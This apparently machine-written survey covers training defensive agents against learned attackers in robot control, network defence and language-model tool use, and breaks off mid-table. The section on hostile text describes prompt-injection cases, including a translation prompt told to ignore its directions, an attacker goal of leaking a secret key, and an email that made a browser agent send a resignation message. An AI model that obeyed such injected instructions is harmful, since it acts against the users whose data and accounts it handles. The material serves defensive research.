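# Attacker agents as training partners for defensive agents, and the effect of adding more of them

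## How a defender is trained against an attacker in simulation

A defensive agent is a program that has to keep doing its job while something tries to stop it. The job may be to keep a robot walking while outside forces push it, to keep a company's network running during a break-in, or to finish a user's errand when an email it reads contains instructions from a stranger. Developers often train such programs in simulation, where falls and break-ins harm nobody and can be repeated many times. They add a second agent to the simulation, the attacker, whose task is to make the first one, the defender, fail. Researchers in robot control call the defender and attacker the protagonist and the adversary, and those in network security call them the blue agent and the red agent.

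Most of these defenders learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each time step the agent receives an observation, and its policy, a rule that usually takes the form of a neural network, chooses an action. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a number called the reward. One full run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below one, so that early rewards count more. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the neural network's weights to make actions followed by high returns more likely, without being told which actions were correct. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains that in a computer network, an attacker can earn reward for discovering a device it did not know of,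 and a defender can earn reward for evicting an intruder from a machine but loses reward for a defensive action that deters nobody.

### One episode, step by step

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated robots against an attacker, including a two-legged walker that moves in a plane. The walker's state consists of seventeen numbers, the angles and velocities of its joints. At each time step, the defender and the attacker both observe this state. The defender chooses how to drive the six joints, and at the same time the attacker chooses a force to apply to each foot. The physics engine computes the next state from the current state and both actions, and the simulator issues a reward. The defender receives this reward and the attacker receives its negative. The cycle then repeats from the new state until the episode ends.

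Pinto and colleagues train the two sides in turn. They hold the attacker's network constant and, for a set number of rounds, collect episodes and then use them to improve the defender. They then hold the defender constant, improve the attacker in the same way, and repeat. Training in which both sides keep learning from their encounters is usually called co-training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), all the networks instead update together at the end of each batch. The attacker in that paper adds its own output, scaled by a strength factor, to the defender's action, so the robot executes a different action from the one the defender chose.

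### The max-min objective

In the notation of Vinitsky and colleagues, with the return written out, the aim of training against a single attacker is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega), \qquad h(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right].$$

θ is the weights of the defender's network and ω is the weights of the attacker's. The expression in brackets is the defender's return for one episode, where r is the reward at step t, which depends on the state s_t, the defender's action a¹_t and the attacker's action a²_t; γ is the discount factor and T is the last step. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all sources of chance, such as the starting state and any randomness in the two policies, so h(θ, ω) is the defender's average return against this attacker. The minimum over ω selects the attacker that gives a particular defender its lowest average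 return, and the maximum over θ selects the defender whose lowest average return is highest.

A defender that solved this problem exactly would have a guarantee that no attacker of the permitted kind could push its expected return below the max-min value. The walker's attacker, for example, is permitted only to push on the feet, up to a set force. Pinto and colleagues point out that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough attacker can always prevent the task, while an attacker with no force gives ordinary reinforcement learning. No one solves the problem exactly for robots like these. The standard exact method needs computation that grows exponentially with the size of the sets of possible actions, so Pinto and colleagues settle for policies that approach the solution. Experiments are then needed to show how close a trained defender has come.

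### Best responses, mixed strategies and exploitability

Game theory has a vocabulary for such contests, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce it. The table gives the payoff to the row player.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player gets the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. A pure strategy is a single row, such as "always rock". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the rows, and the player draws a row from it each time they play.

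A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times over 100 rounds. If the opponent keeps playing at those rates, rock earns an average of 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45 per round, paper earns 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, so scissors is the best response. Always playing scissors is risky, though, because an opponent who noticed would switch to rock.

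In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and its only equilibrium has both players choose each shape with probability one third. The row player's equilibrium payoff, here zero, is the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Exploitability is 0 for the equal mixture, 0.35 for the player who overuses paper, and 1 for "always rock". *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which is the same number in a zero-sum game.

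When agents are trained, a pure strategy is a trained network rather than a row of a payoff matrix. A mixed strategy is a distribution over several networks, one of which is drawn at the start of each episode. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the most general form of the max-min problem searches over such distributions for both sides. Earlier work on robust control had mostly looked for one best defender and one best attacker, but an equilibrium between two single policies may not exist. Adding random noise to one network's actions is a poor substitute for a mixture, because the noise changes at each step, whereas a mixture uses the same policy for the whole episode. Exploitability also has to be estimated. One can train a new attacker against a finished defender and measure how far the defender's return falls, but a better attacker might have lowered it further.

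### An intruder in a network

The second setting is a ten-node computer network that Kunz and colleagues simulated in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. The network has known weaknesses, firewall rules and a few critical resources. The attacker and defender take turns. The attacker exploits a weakness to obtain credentials, then uses them to take over more nodes. It observes only what it has discovered so far. The defender sees which nodes the attacker has infected and the state of all firewall rules and services. It can reset a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service.

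At each step, the defender receives the negative of the attacker's last reward. With this reward alone, the game would be zero-sum, but the defender could score well by shutting the network down. Kunz and colleagues therefore required it to keep 60% of the network available, with a penalty of 5,000 for falling short. When two randomly acting agents played each other, the attacker averaged 61.2 and the defender −5,061.2. Because of the penalty, the two rewards no longer sum to zero, so the game is general-sum.

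### Hostile text and the language-model agent

In the third setting, the defender is a language model that uses tools to search the web, read mail and edit files, and the attacker tries to manipulate it with text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of words, so it may follow text in the material as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named this attack prompt injection and relayed an example from Riley Goodside. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a different sentence, and the model complied. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks, applies the term to any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if a human reader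 cannot see the prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injections. A direct injection comes from the user and is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect injection is in third-party content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a tool's output.

The attacker and defender train in a loop with the same basic structure as the walker's, but with more checks. It begins with a task, a defender and a place where outside text enters the defender's run, such as a search result. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. It drafts an attack, tests and revises it using a tool that queries the defender, and submits a final version. The trial runs do not count. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering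 something a real outsider could not reach, the attacker's reward is zero. Otherwise, the attack text goes into the chosen place, the defender resumes from there, and the algorithm scores and updates both models.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, let the attacker inject several times within one task. Before each attempt it sees the defender's visible messages and tool calls and its own earlier attempts, but not the defender's private reasoning. The rewards, given once at the end, are these:

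| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attack fails, task completed | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The 0.05 is a small bonus for a properly formatted attack. The attacker earns it whether or not the defender finishes its task, so it has no incentive merely to disrupt the task, and training will teach the defender little about attackers that do. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains teams of language-model agents, has a similar gap. In its stated max-min objective, the defenders maximise, and the attackers minimise, the defenders' total reward minus the attackers'. But the attackers' actual reward has terms for safety and formatting and none for the defenders' task. The max-min formula therefore describes training less accurately in general-sum games than it does for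 the walker. General-sum games also lack a convenient property of two-player zero-sum games, noted by Cloud and colleagues, that combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium.

### Scripted, frozen and learning attackers

Some attackers do not learn but follow a script that a person wrote. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes two scripted attackers from a public competition in network defence. B-line is given the network's layout and heads for the operational server in as few steps as possible. Meander has no map and works through each part of the network host by host. Scripted attackers need few resources and behave repeatably, and a defender can memorise their behaviour.

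A frozen attacker has a learned policy whose weights no longer change. It may be an off-the-shelf language model or a copy saved from an earlier stage of training. Its behaviour can still change in response to the defender. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues use for testing has the same weights for every defender, but it rewrites its next injection based on how the last one went. It cannot improve from one episode to the next.

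A learning attacker improves during training and changes its attacks as the defender closes old weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against one of three kinds of attacker: a frozen, prompted language model, the same kind of model with access to the query tool, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. On direct injections outside the training set, defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and performed best at the end. A training run can also mix these three kinds of attacker or draw on a pool of many attackers.

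### Training against an attacker and testing with one

The defender does not learn during a test. Kunz and colleagues load the saved agents, switch learning off, and typically run 25 episodes for each pairing. One of their attackers had trained alone on an undefended network, where it scored about 321. It scored 127 (±52) against a defender trained on a randomly acting attacker, and 99 (±23) against a defender co-trained with a learning attacker. The comparison is informative because neither defender had faced this attacker before, but the difference between the two defenders may be chance given these margins.

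A low score for the attacker can also mean that the attacker is bad. In an earlier run by the same group, the simulator ended the episode whenever the defender broke its availability rule. This happened constantly early in training, so the attacker never got far enough into the network to learn anything. It scored 6 against its training partner and still scored 6 when the researchers removed the defender, so the low score was not evidence of a good defence. After the researchers let episodes continue past a violation, a newly trained attacker scored 96 against its partner and 310 on the undefended network.

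Wallace and colleagues use the same attacker, GPT-Red, both to generate training attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to measure how robust the model has become. To keep training and testing separate, they train on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and test on the stronger half. They also hold out whole datasets, the entire domain of agentic coding, and attacks written by people. Only the human-written attacks come from a different source, while the tests with GPT-Red's own attacks measure resistance to harder attacks from the attacker the model trained against.

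## Why attackers are placed in training, and why one attacker can be too few

Designers train a defender against a learning attacker because they cannot list every weakness of the defender in advance. The attacker looks for whatever weakness the defender has at the moment, and it improves as the defender does, so training stays difficult. The skills the defender gains should then protect it from attacks it has never met. Of these claims, the last matters most in practice but has the weakest support.

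### Origins in robot control

Pinto and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They took it from robust control, a branch of engineering that treats errors in a model as disturbances to the system. For example, if a floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, the robot moves as though an extra force were pushing against its feet. A robot that can cope with every such force should therefore cope with an inaccurate simulator.

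One alternative was to list the quantities that might differ between the simulator and reality, such as mass and friction, and train on different combinations of them. Pinto and colleagues rejected this because nobody can list every way in which the two differ. A robot also cannot practise against every possible sequence of forces. An attacker rewarded when the robot does badly narrows the search to the sequences that cause trouble.

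They also wanted to improve the robot's bad outcomes rather than its average one. Their target was the conditional value at risk,

$$\rho_{RC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right],$$

where ρ is the return and Q_α(ρ) is the value below which a share α of the returns falls. With α at 0.1, this is the average of the worst tenth of returns. Their method has no explicit α. The limit on the attacker's force does the same job, because a stronger attacker concentrates training on worse outcomes.

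### Weaknesses that people miss

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a learned attacker with four standard ways of testing a four-legged robot. In simulation, the robot walked over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while its body was pushed with a force of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The standard tests used a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts. None of them toppled the robot in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker, working within the same force range, toppled it every time.

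Shi and colleagues then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the robot with joysticks, by pushing it and interfering with its steering commands. Three managed to bring it down, and the quickest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average. A learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers had limited it to five actions per second and hidden the robot's joint data from it. The volunteers had only five minutes each, and the attacker had already practised on this robot in simulation. Still, the contest shows that a controller can have serious weaknesses that knowledgeable people don't find quickly.

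OpenAI makes a similar claim about the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI said the attacker had found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In one demonstration, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation message instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had reduced the number of successful injections, so the claim so far is about finding attacks rather than strengthening the defence.

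Using an attacker still requires judgement, because the designer must decide what the attacker may do and what earns it reward. Shi and colleagues first gave the attacker the negative of the robot's reward, and it learned to make the robot walk badly but not to make it fall. It succeeded once they rewarded it for falls, with smaller rewards for tilting, shaking and overloaded joints. The available actions mattered too. The team attacked a much stronger controller, which had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition. Within tight limits, false steering commands, false orientation readings and pushes each failed alone, but any two combined succeeded, so a designer who had permitted only pushes would have concluded that the controller was safe.

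### Finding the current weakness

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a walking robot with random pushes from the front and back but deliberately left out pushes from the side. The first attacker they trained against it learned to push it leftward. After further training with this attacker, the robot resisted leftward pushes better but remained vulnerable to rightward ones. A new attacker found that weakness, and after another round of training the robot resisted pushes in both directions.

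A single attacker can miss some of a defender's weaknesses. Shi and colleagues report that each training run usually settles on one way of attacking, even if the controller has several weaknesses. They obtained different attacks by changing the reward: one made the robot fall, another made its body hit its own leg, and a third overloaded a knee motor. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give a general reason to expect this. An attacker usually improves by gradient descent, which makes small changes in whichever direction currently helps. The attacker can therefore stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a quite different attack would do more damage.

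### Keeping the training difficult

A defender can memorise a scripted attacker or a fixed set of recorded attacks, and once it resists all the recorded attacks, it has little left to learn from them. To prevent this memorising, known as overfitting, Pinto and colleagues let the attacker learn too, and Wallace and colleagues later got better results from a learning attacker than from a frozen one. Recorded attacks are still useful if developers keep replacing them. OpenAI trains new versions of its browser agent on attacks from its best automated attacker and, ITPro reports, prioritises those that currently succeed.

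*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) compares defenders trained against a learning attacker with defenders trained against one that acts at random. In its game, four defenders stand at one end of a board with ten lanes, and the attacker spends energy to send units towards them. After 500 episodes of co-training with the learning attacker, the defenders spread out across the lanes in 92.6% of episodes and gathered in a single lane to concentrate their fire in 81.4%. With the random attacker, these figures were 13.2% and 9.3%. Hill concludes that such tactics develop only when both sides keep learning.

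The defenders with the random attacker still survived much longer, 216 steps against 83, because they had an easier opponent. Hill did not test both teams against the same unfamiliar attacker, so his results show that co-training changes how defenders play, but not that it makes them harder to beat. He also reports that survival times rose overall but dipped repeatedly, which he attributes to the attacker discovering new tactics. An attacker that sends units down both sides of the board teaches the defenders to spread out, which makes sending a strong pair down one lane more effective. The attacker can keep changing in such a cycle without getting stronger.

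Training can also become too difficult. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller whose attacker can set physically impossible conditions. The controller would have to fly worse in real conditions to do better in impossible ones. Shi and colleagues found that too many attacks made their robots overcautious. When they retrained the competition controller, they therefore gave it only a 5% chance of meeting the attacker and used random disturbances otherwise. Retraining changed its error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 metres per second on four kinds of terrain, and a newly trained attacker could no longer topple it.

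### Random variation instead of an attacker

The main rival to a learning attacker is domain randomisation, in which the designer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for every episode. In the notation of Vinitsky and colleagues, simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P(\Xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right],$$

where ξ is one set of conditions, such as a mass and a friction value, P(Ξ) is the distribution from which the simulator draws it, and J(θ, ξ) is the return of a defender with weights θ under those conditions. An average has replaced the minimum of the max-min objective. *RRLS* (2024), a set of benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning, points out that domain randomisation therefore does not optimise the worst case. The timing differs as well. As *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial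 Attacks and Training* (2024) explains, randomisation sets the conditions at the start of an episode, whereas an attacker can respond at every step.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. They gave randomisation an advantage by training it on the same ranges of mass and friction used in the first round of tests. A further round used eight new combinations, with high friction on some body parts and low friction on the rest. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, each with the same total experience.

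| Robot and test | No attacker | Randomisation | One attacker | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, randomised range | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 |
| Hopper, new combinations | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 |
| Half-Cheetah, randomised range | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 |
| Half-Cheetah, new combinations | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 |
| Ant, randomised range | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 |
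| Ant, new combinations | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 |

Randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant. On Half-Cheetah, it did 32% worse than training with no disturbance, even though the test conditions came from its own training range, in which friction ran from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the defender had become good at moving on very slippery ground and much worse elsewhere. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, randomisation became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah too. A designer could hardly have foreseen the poor Half-Cheetah result from the range alone, since Ant trained on the same range without harm.

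On the new combinations for Hopper, randomisation and three attackers gave similar average scores, 1,636 and 1,598, but the results also differed in how much they varied across the eight tests. The randomised defender scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, while the defender trained with three attackers scored more than 2,000 on five and about 600 on the other three. Training with attackers is meant to improve the worst case, yet here it produced a much lower worst score than randomisation. A likely reason is that these attackers could only add to the robot's own joint actions, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers cannot imitate every change in friction or mass.

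Choosing very wide ranges does not solve the problem either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three learning algorithms on 18 control tasks, with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. The two widest ranges covered all of the harder test conditions, but they did not consistently beat the narrower ones. In a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, the narrowest range did well even though all the harder tests lay outside it. They suggest that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each part of it. They reported only the best training run for each setting, so their results are weak evidence of how reliable any range is.

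Training with random disturbances also leaves weaknesses that an attacker can find. Shi and colleagues trained a robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a robot trained without the pushes, but a learned attacker with the same maximum force still toppled it. Further training with the attacker made it even more robust, which suggests that it helps to use the two methods together.

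### Whether the robustness carries over

Pinto and colleagues trained their robots at normal mass and friction and tested them at other values. The robots trained with an attacker lost less performance, even though the attacker had never changed either quantity. Some also did better with no disturbance. The best walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained without an attacker, although the hopping and swimming robots showed almost no difference.

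Vinitsky and colleagues could not reproduce this consistently. Adding one attacker made their Hopper slightly worse on the first round of tests but much better on the new combinations, and it hardly changed Half-Cheetah's results on either. They suspect the attack design explains the difference. Pinto and colleagues had chosen by hand where the attacker could apply its forces, such as the walker's feet, and forces on the feet resemble changes in friction more closely than additions to the robot's joint actions do. If they are right, part of the original success came from the designers' knowledge of what was likely to go wrong.

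Results outside robot control are mixed too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests randomised training, rather than a learning attacker, on language-model agents that use tools. Training a three-billion-parameter model with several kinds of disturbance closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by runtime errors, which had not occurred in training, perhaps because the model had learned to keep retrying. It did not help the model choose correctly when a distracting tool had the same name as the right one. In simulated driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that defenders trained with existing methods often did well against the attackers they had trained with but worse against unfamiliar ones.

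### A worked example with two winds

Vinitsky and colleagues give an example of how a defender can become too specialised. A robot has to walk east while an attacker creates a wind from the north or the south. The robot must choose how to walk before it knows the wind's direction, and the attacker tries to keep the robot's score low. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | North wind | South wind |
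|---|---|---|
| **Lean into a north wind** | 1 | −1 |
| **Lean into a south wind** | −1 | 1 |
| **Walk carefully** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that trains only in a north wind learns to lean into it, because leaning scores 1 and careful walking scores 0.5. In a south wind, the same robot scores −1. A robot that trains equally often in both winds would average 0 by leaning either way, so it learns to walk carefully, which scores 0.5 in either wind. If the north wind blows in a share p of episodes, leaning into it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.75, so careful walking is the best response as long as each wind blows in at least a quarter of the episodes.

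The value of this game is 0.5, so careful walking has an exploitability of 0 and leaning has an exploitability of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. The leaning robot is easier to defeat, even though it looks best in training.

Letting the single attacker learn may not solve the problem. Suppose the two sides take turns and each switches to its best response. The robot leans into the north wind, the attacker changes to a south wind, the robot leans the other way, and the attacker changes back. The robot never learns to walk carefully, because leaning is always better against whichever wind it faces. Smaller updates might break this cycle. A pool with one attacker for each wind avoids it by putting both winds in the same training batch, although two attackers that both blew from the north would be no better than one.

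### Swapping attackers between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues used a cross-play test to look for this kind of specialisation in their simulated robots. They repeated the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the networks' initial weights and other chance events. They then tested each defender against the attackers from every run, with 20 trials per pairing.

Defenders trained with one attacker did well against that attacker but very badly against attackers from other seeds, even though those attackers followed the same rules and had the same limit on their strength. These defenders would have seemed robust if judged only by their scores at the end of training. Defenders trained with three attackers held up against both their own attackers and those from other seeds.

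Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the attackers in the groups of three might have been weaker. In testing, the defenders trained with one attacker faced other single attackers, while those trained with three faced other groups of three. Each score for the defenders trained with three was also an average over three attackers, which could hide a bad result against one of them. Testing both sets of defenders against both sets of attackers would have shown whether the defenders were stronger or the attackers weaker.

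Vinitsky and colleagues cite the tests with altered mass and friction as evidence that the defenders became stronger, since the attackers' strength plays no part in those tests. Average return on new combinations of mass and friction was 75% higher for Hopper, 7% higher for Half-Cheetah and 2% higher for Ant after training with three attackers instead of one. Weak attackers alone can't easily explain the Hopper result. The gain for Ant is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the evidence for a real improvement comes mainly from Hopper and, less firmly, from Half-Cheetah.

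## What "more attackers" can mean

Vinitsky and colleagues trained a robot with three attackers instead of one, but the simulator drew only one of them for each episode. In other work, "more attackers" means several hostile agents acting at once, or old versions of one attacker saved during training. A claim about more attackers may refer to any of five quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
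|---|---|---|
| Pool size | The number of separate attacker policies from which the simulator draws one opponent per episode | Three networks take turns pushing a robot |
| Simultaneous attackers | The number of attackers acting in the same episode | Three intruders move through a company's network together |
| Generations | The number of successive attacker versions the defender trains against, including saved ones | A defender meets today's attacker and nine older copies of it |
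| Kinds of attack | The number of attacks that differ in their effect on defenders | A north wind and a south wind |
| Effort per attacker | The training, or the number of trial attacks, that each attacker gets | An attacker rehearses an injection 50 times instead of five |

Vinitsky and colleagues varied the pool size. If the n attackers have weights ω₁ to ωₙ, and h is again the defender's average return, their objective is

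$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta,\omega_i).$$

Each attacker lowers its own term, and the defender raises the average of all the terms. With n = 1, this is the max-min objective for a single attacker.

Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, study attackers that act together. They train a team of N agents, each with a cooperative policy and a hostile one. For each phase of training they draw a ratio R between 0 and 1, and in every episode of that phase, R × N agents (rounded up) use their hostile policies. In a team of four with R = 0.3, two agents attack and two do the task. Adding an attacker therefore also removes a defender, and both changes make the task harder.

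A simple way to count kinds of attack is to treat two attackers as the same kind if every defender gets the same return against both. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, go further and call an agent redundant if it behaves exactly like some mixture of the others. In some of their examples, one or two dimensions are enough to describe how a population of 40 agents performs against one another. Comparing attackers by defenders' returns also requires varied defenders. In the earlier example of the two winds, the careful walker scores 0.5 in either, so a test with that walker alone would count the winds as one kind.

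Designers can add kinds of attack without adding attackers. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains four language models to write code changes that do a requested job but hide a security weakness, and four more to review the changes. In the narrower experiment, the attackers hide seven classes of weakness in one web application. The broader one adds six applications and five classes, still with four attackers.

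The same pool of attackers can also make more attempts. OpenAI's GPT-Red revises an injection after trial runs against the defender, and allowing it more trials would give it a better chance of finding one that works. Changing how attackers are trained can also strengthen them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that attackers trained to pursue specified goals find weaknesses much better than attackers without such goals.

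### Ten copies of one attacker, or one attacker with ten attacks

A single attacker that chooses at random among ten attacks at the start of each episode exposes the defender to more kinds of attack than a pool of ten identical attackers that all use the same one.

For the defender, the ten copies are equivalent to one attacker. The attacker that randomises is equivalent to a pool of ten attackers with one attack each if it chooses each attack with probability one tenth, because the defender's average return is then the same sum as in the objective above, with n = 10.

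In the example of the two winds, training against ten attackers that all blow from the north teaches the robot to lean, but it learns to walk carefully from a single attacker that picks one of the winds by coin toss before each episode and keeps it until the end.

Adding copies of an attacker to a mixed pool can even do harm. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors doesn't change the set of possible mixtures. But a simulator that draws uniformly from the pool will choose scissors half the time. A pool of nine north attackers and one south attacker produces a north wind in 90% of episodes. That is above the 75% at which leaning starts to work better than careful walking, so the robot learns to lean even though it trained against both kinds of attack.

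The equivalence leaves out an advantage that a pool has when the attackers are learning. Each attacker in a pool has its own weights and can specialise. To match the pool, a single attacker must store every attack in one network and keep to one randomly chosen attack for a whole episode, which it cannot do if its only randomness is step-by-step noise. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest including a source of randomness in what a single attacker observes, which could let it choose an attack and keep to it. They leave open whether this would remove the benefit of a pool.

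### Attackers that learn side by side

The simplest way to build a pool is to fix the number of attackers in advance and train them all alongside the defender. Vinitsky and colleagues start each attacker with different random weights and train it only on the episodes in which it took part. Their reward does not encourage variety, so they rely on the starting weights and the randomness of learning to make the attackers different. They expect all the attackers to end up the same if the defender has only one weakness.

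Pahwa and colleagues also keep four models on each side, but they replace members, so more than four attackers can take part over the whole run. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the model with the lowest score and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of a stronger model or a blend of two. The score combines a model's results with how much it differs from its nearest peer.

### A pool that grows by best responses

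A pool can also start small and gain members during training. The standard procedure is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An oracle here is any method, usually reinforcement learning, that finds a good response to given opponents. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the double oracle algorithm of 2003 and to research on co-evolution, in which several populations evolve against one another.

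PSRO begins with one or a few policies on each side and repeats four steps:

1. Run every defender in the pool against every attacker and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, like rock-paper-scissors, and solve it for a mixed strategy on each side. Let p_i be the probability of defender i and q_j the probability of attacker j.
3. Freeze the existing policies and train a new one for each side against the other side's mixture. In the zero-sum case, the new defender and the new attacker aim for

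$$\max_{\theta}\sum_j q_j\,h(\theta,\omega_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\omega}\sum_i p_i\,h(\theta_i,\omega).$$

4. Add the new policies to the pools and return to the first step. Stop when neither new policy improves on its side's mixture, or when the budget runs out.

Freezing the opponents makes the third step an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the learner's environment no longer changes as it learns. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies the procedure to network defence. Each policy is a complete way of attacking or defending the network, and each entry in the payoff table requires many simulator runs.

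The wind game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that at the start the robot has learned only to lean into a north wind, and the attacker has learned only to produce one.

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Solution of the small game | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | The only available pair | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | Attacker always chooses south | Lean south |
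| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | Both sides mix half and half | Careful walking |
| 4 | All three | North, south | Robot always walks carefully | None |

In the third round, the winds are equally likely, so careful walking is again the best response. In the fourth round, no wind can lower the robot's score below 0.5 and no way of walking can raise it above 0.5, so the procedure stops.

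The rule for choosing the mixture has a large effect. Lanctot and colleagues show that putting all the weight on the newest opponent turns PSRO into iterated best response, which cycled in the earlier wind example. Weighting all previous opponents equally gives fictitious play, and solving for an equilibrium, as in the table, gives double oracle. An equilibrium may give some attackers no weight. In the second round, for example, the north wind has probability zero, so the new defender never practises against it even though it is in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried rules that give every policy a minimum probability.

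In large games the best responses are only approximate, so if training fails to find a better attacker, there may be none, or the search may have been too short. Each round of PSRO also normally adds a generation, enlarges the pool and uses another training run, so these quantities change together. Lanctot and colleagues describe a parallel version that fixes the number of generations in advance and trains them all at once, each against policies from its own level and those below.

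### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, combined training several agents at once with a growing pool of opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call this method league training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained twelve agents simultaneously. Three were main agents, which were meant to become strong, and nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses. Three exploiters targeted the main agents, and six targeted the league as a whole.

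From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player in the league. Main agents played half their games against these past players, most often those they had trouble beating. The chance of meeting a past player was proportional to (1 − x) raised to a chosen power, where x is the main agent's probability of beating that player, so main agents never played past players they always beat. The system reset the exploiters of the main agents to their starting weights after each saved copy, which encouraged them to find new strategies.

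AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents and created almost 900 players over 44 days. Its attackers could therefore be counted as one per game, nine exploiters in training or several hundred saved opponents.

### What a comparison holds fixed

Suppose a researcher trains a defender against one attacker for 12,000 episodes and wants to know whether training against three attackers, sampled equally often, would be better. Researchers commonly set the training budget for this comparison in one of two ways.

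| Arrangement | Attackers | Episodes per attacker | Episodes for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
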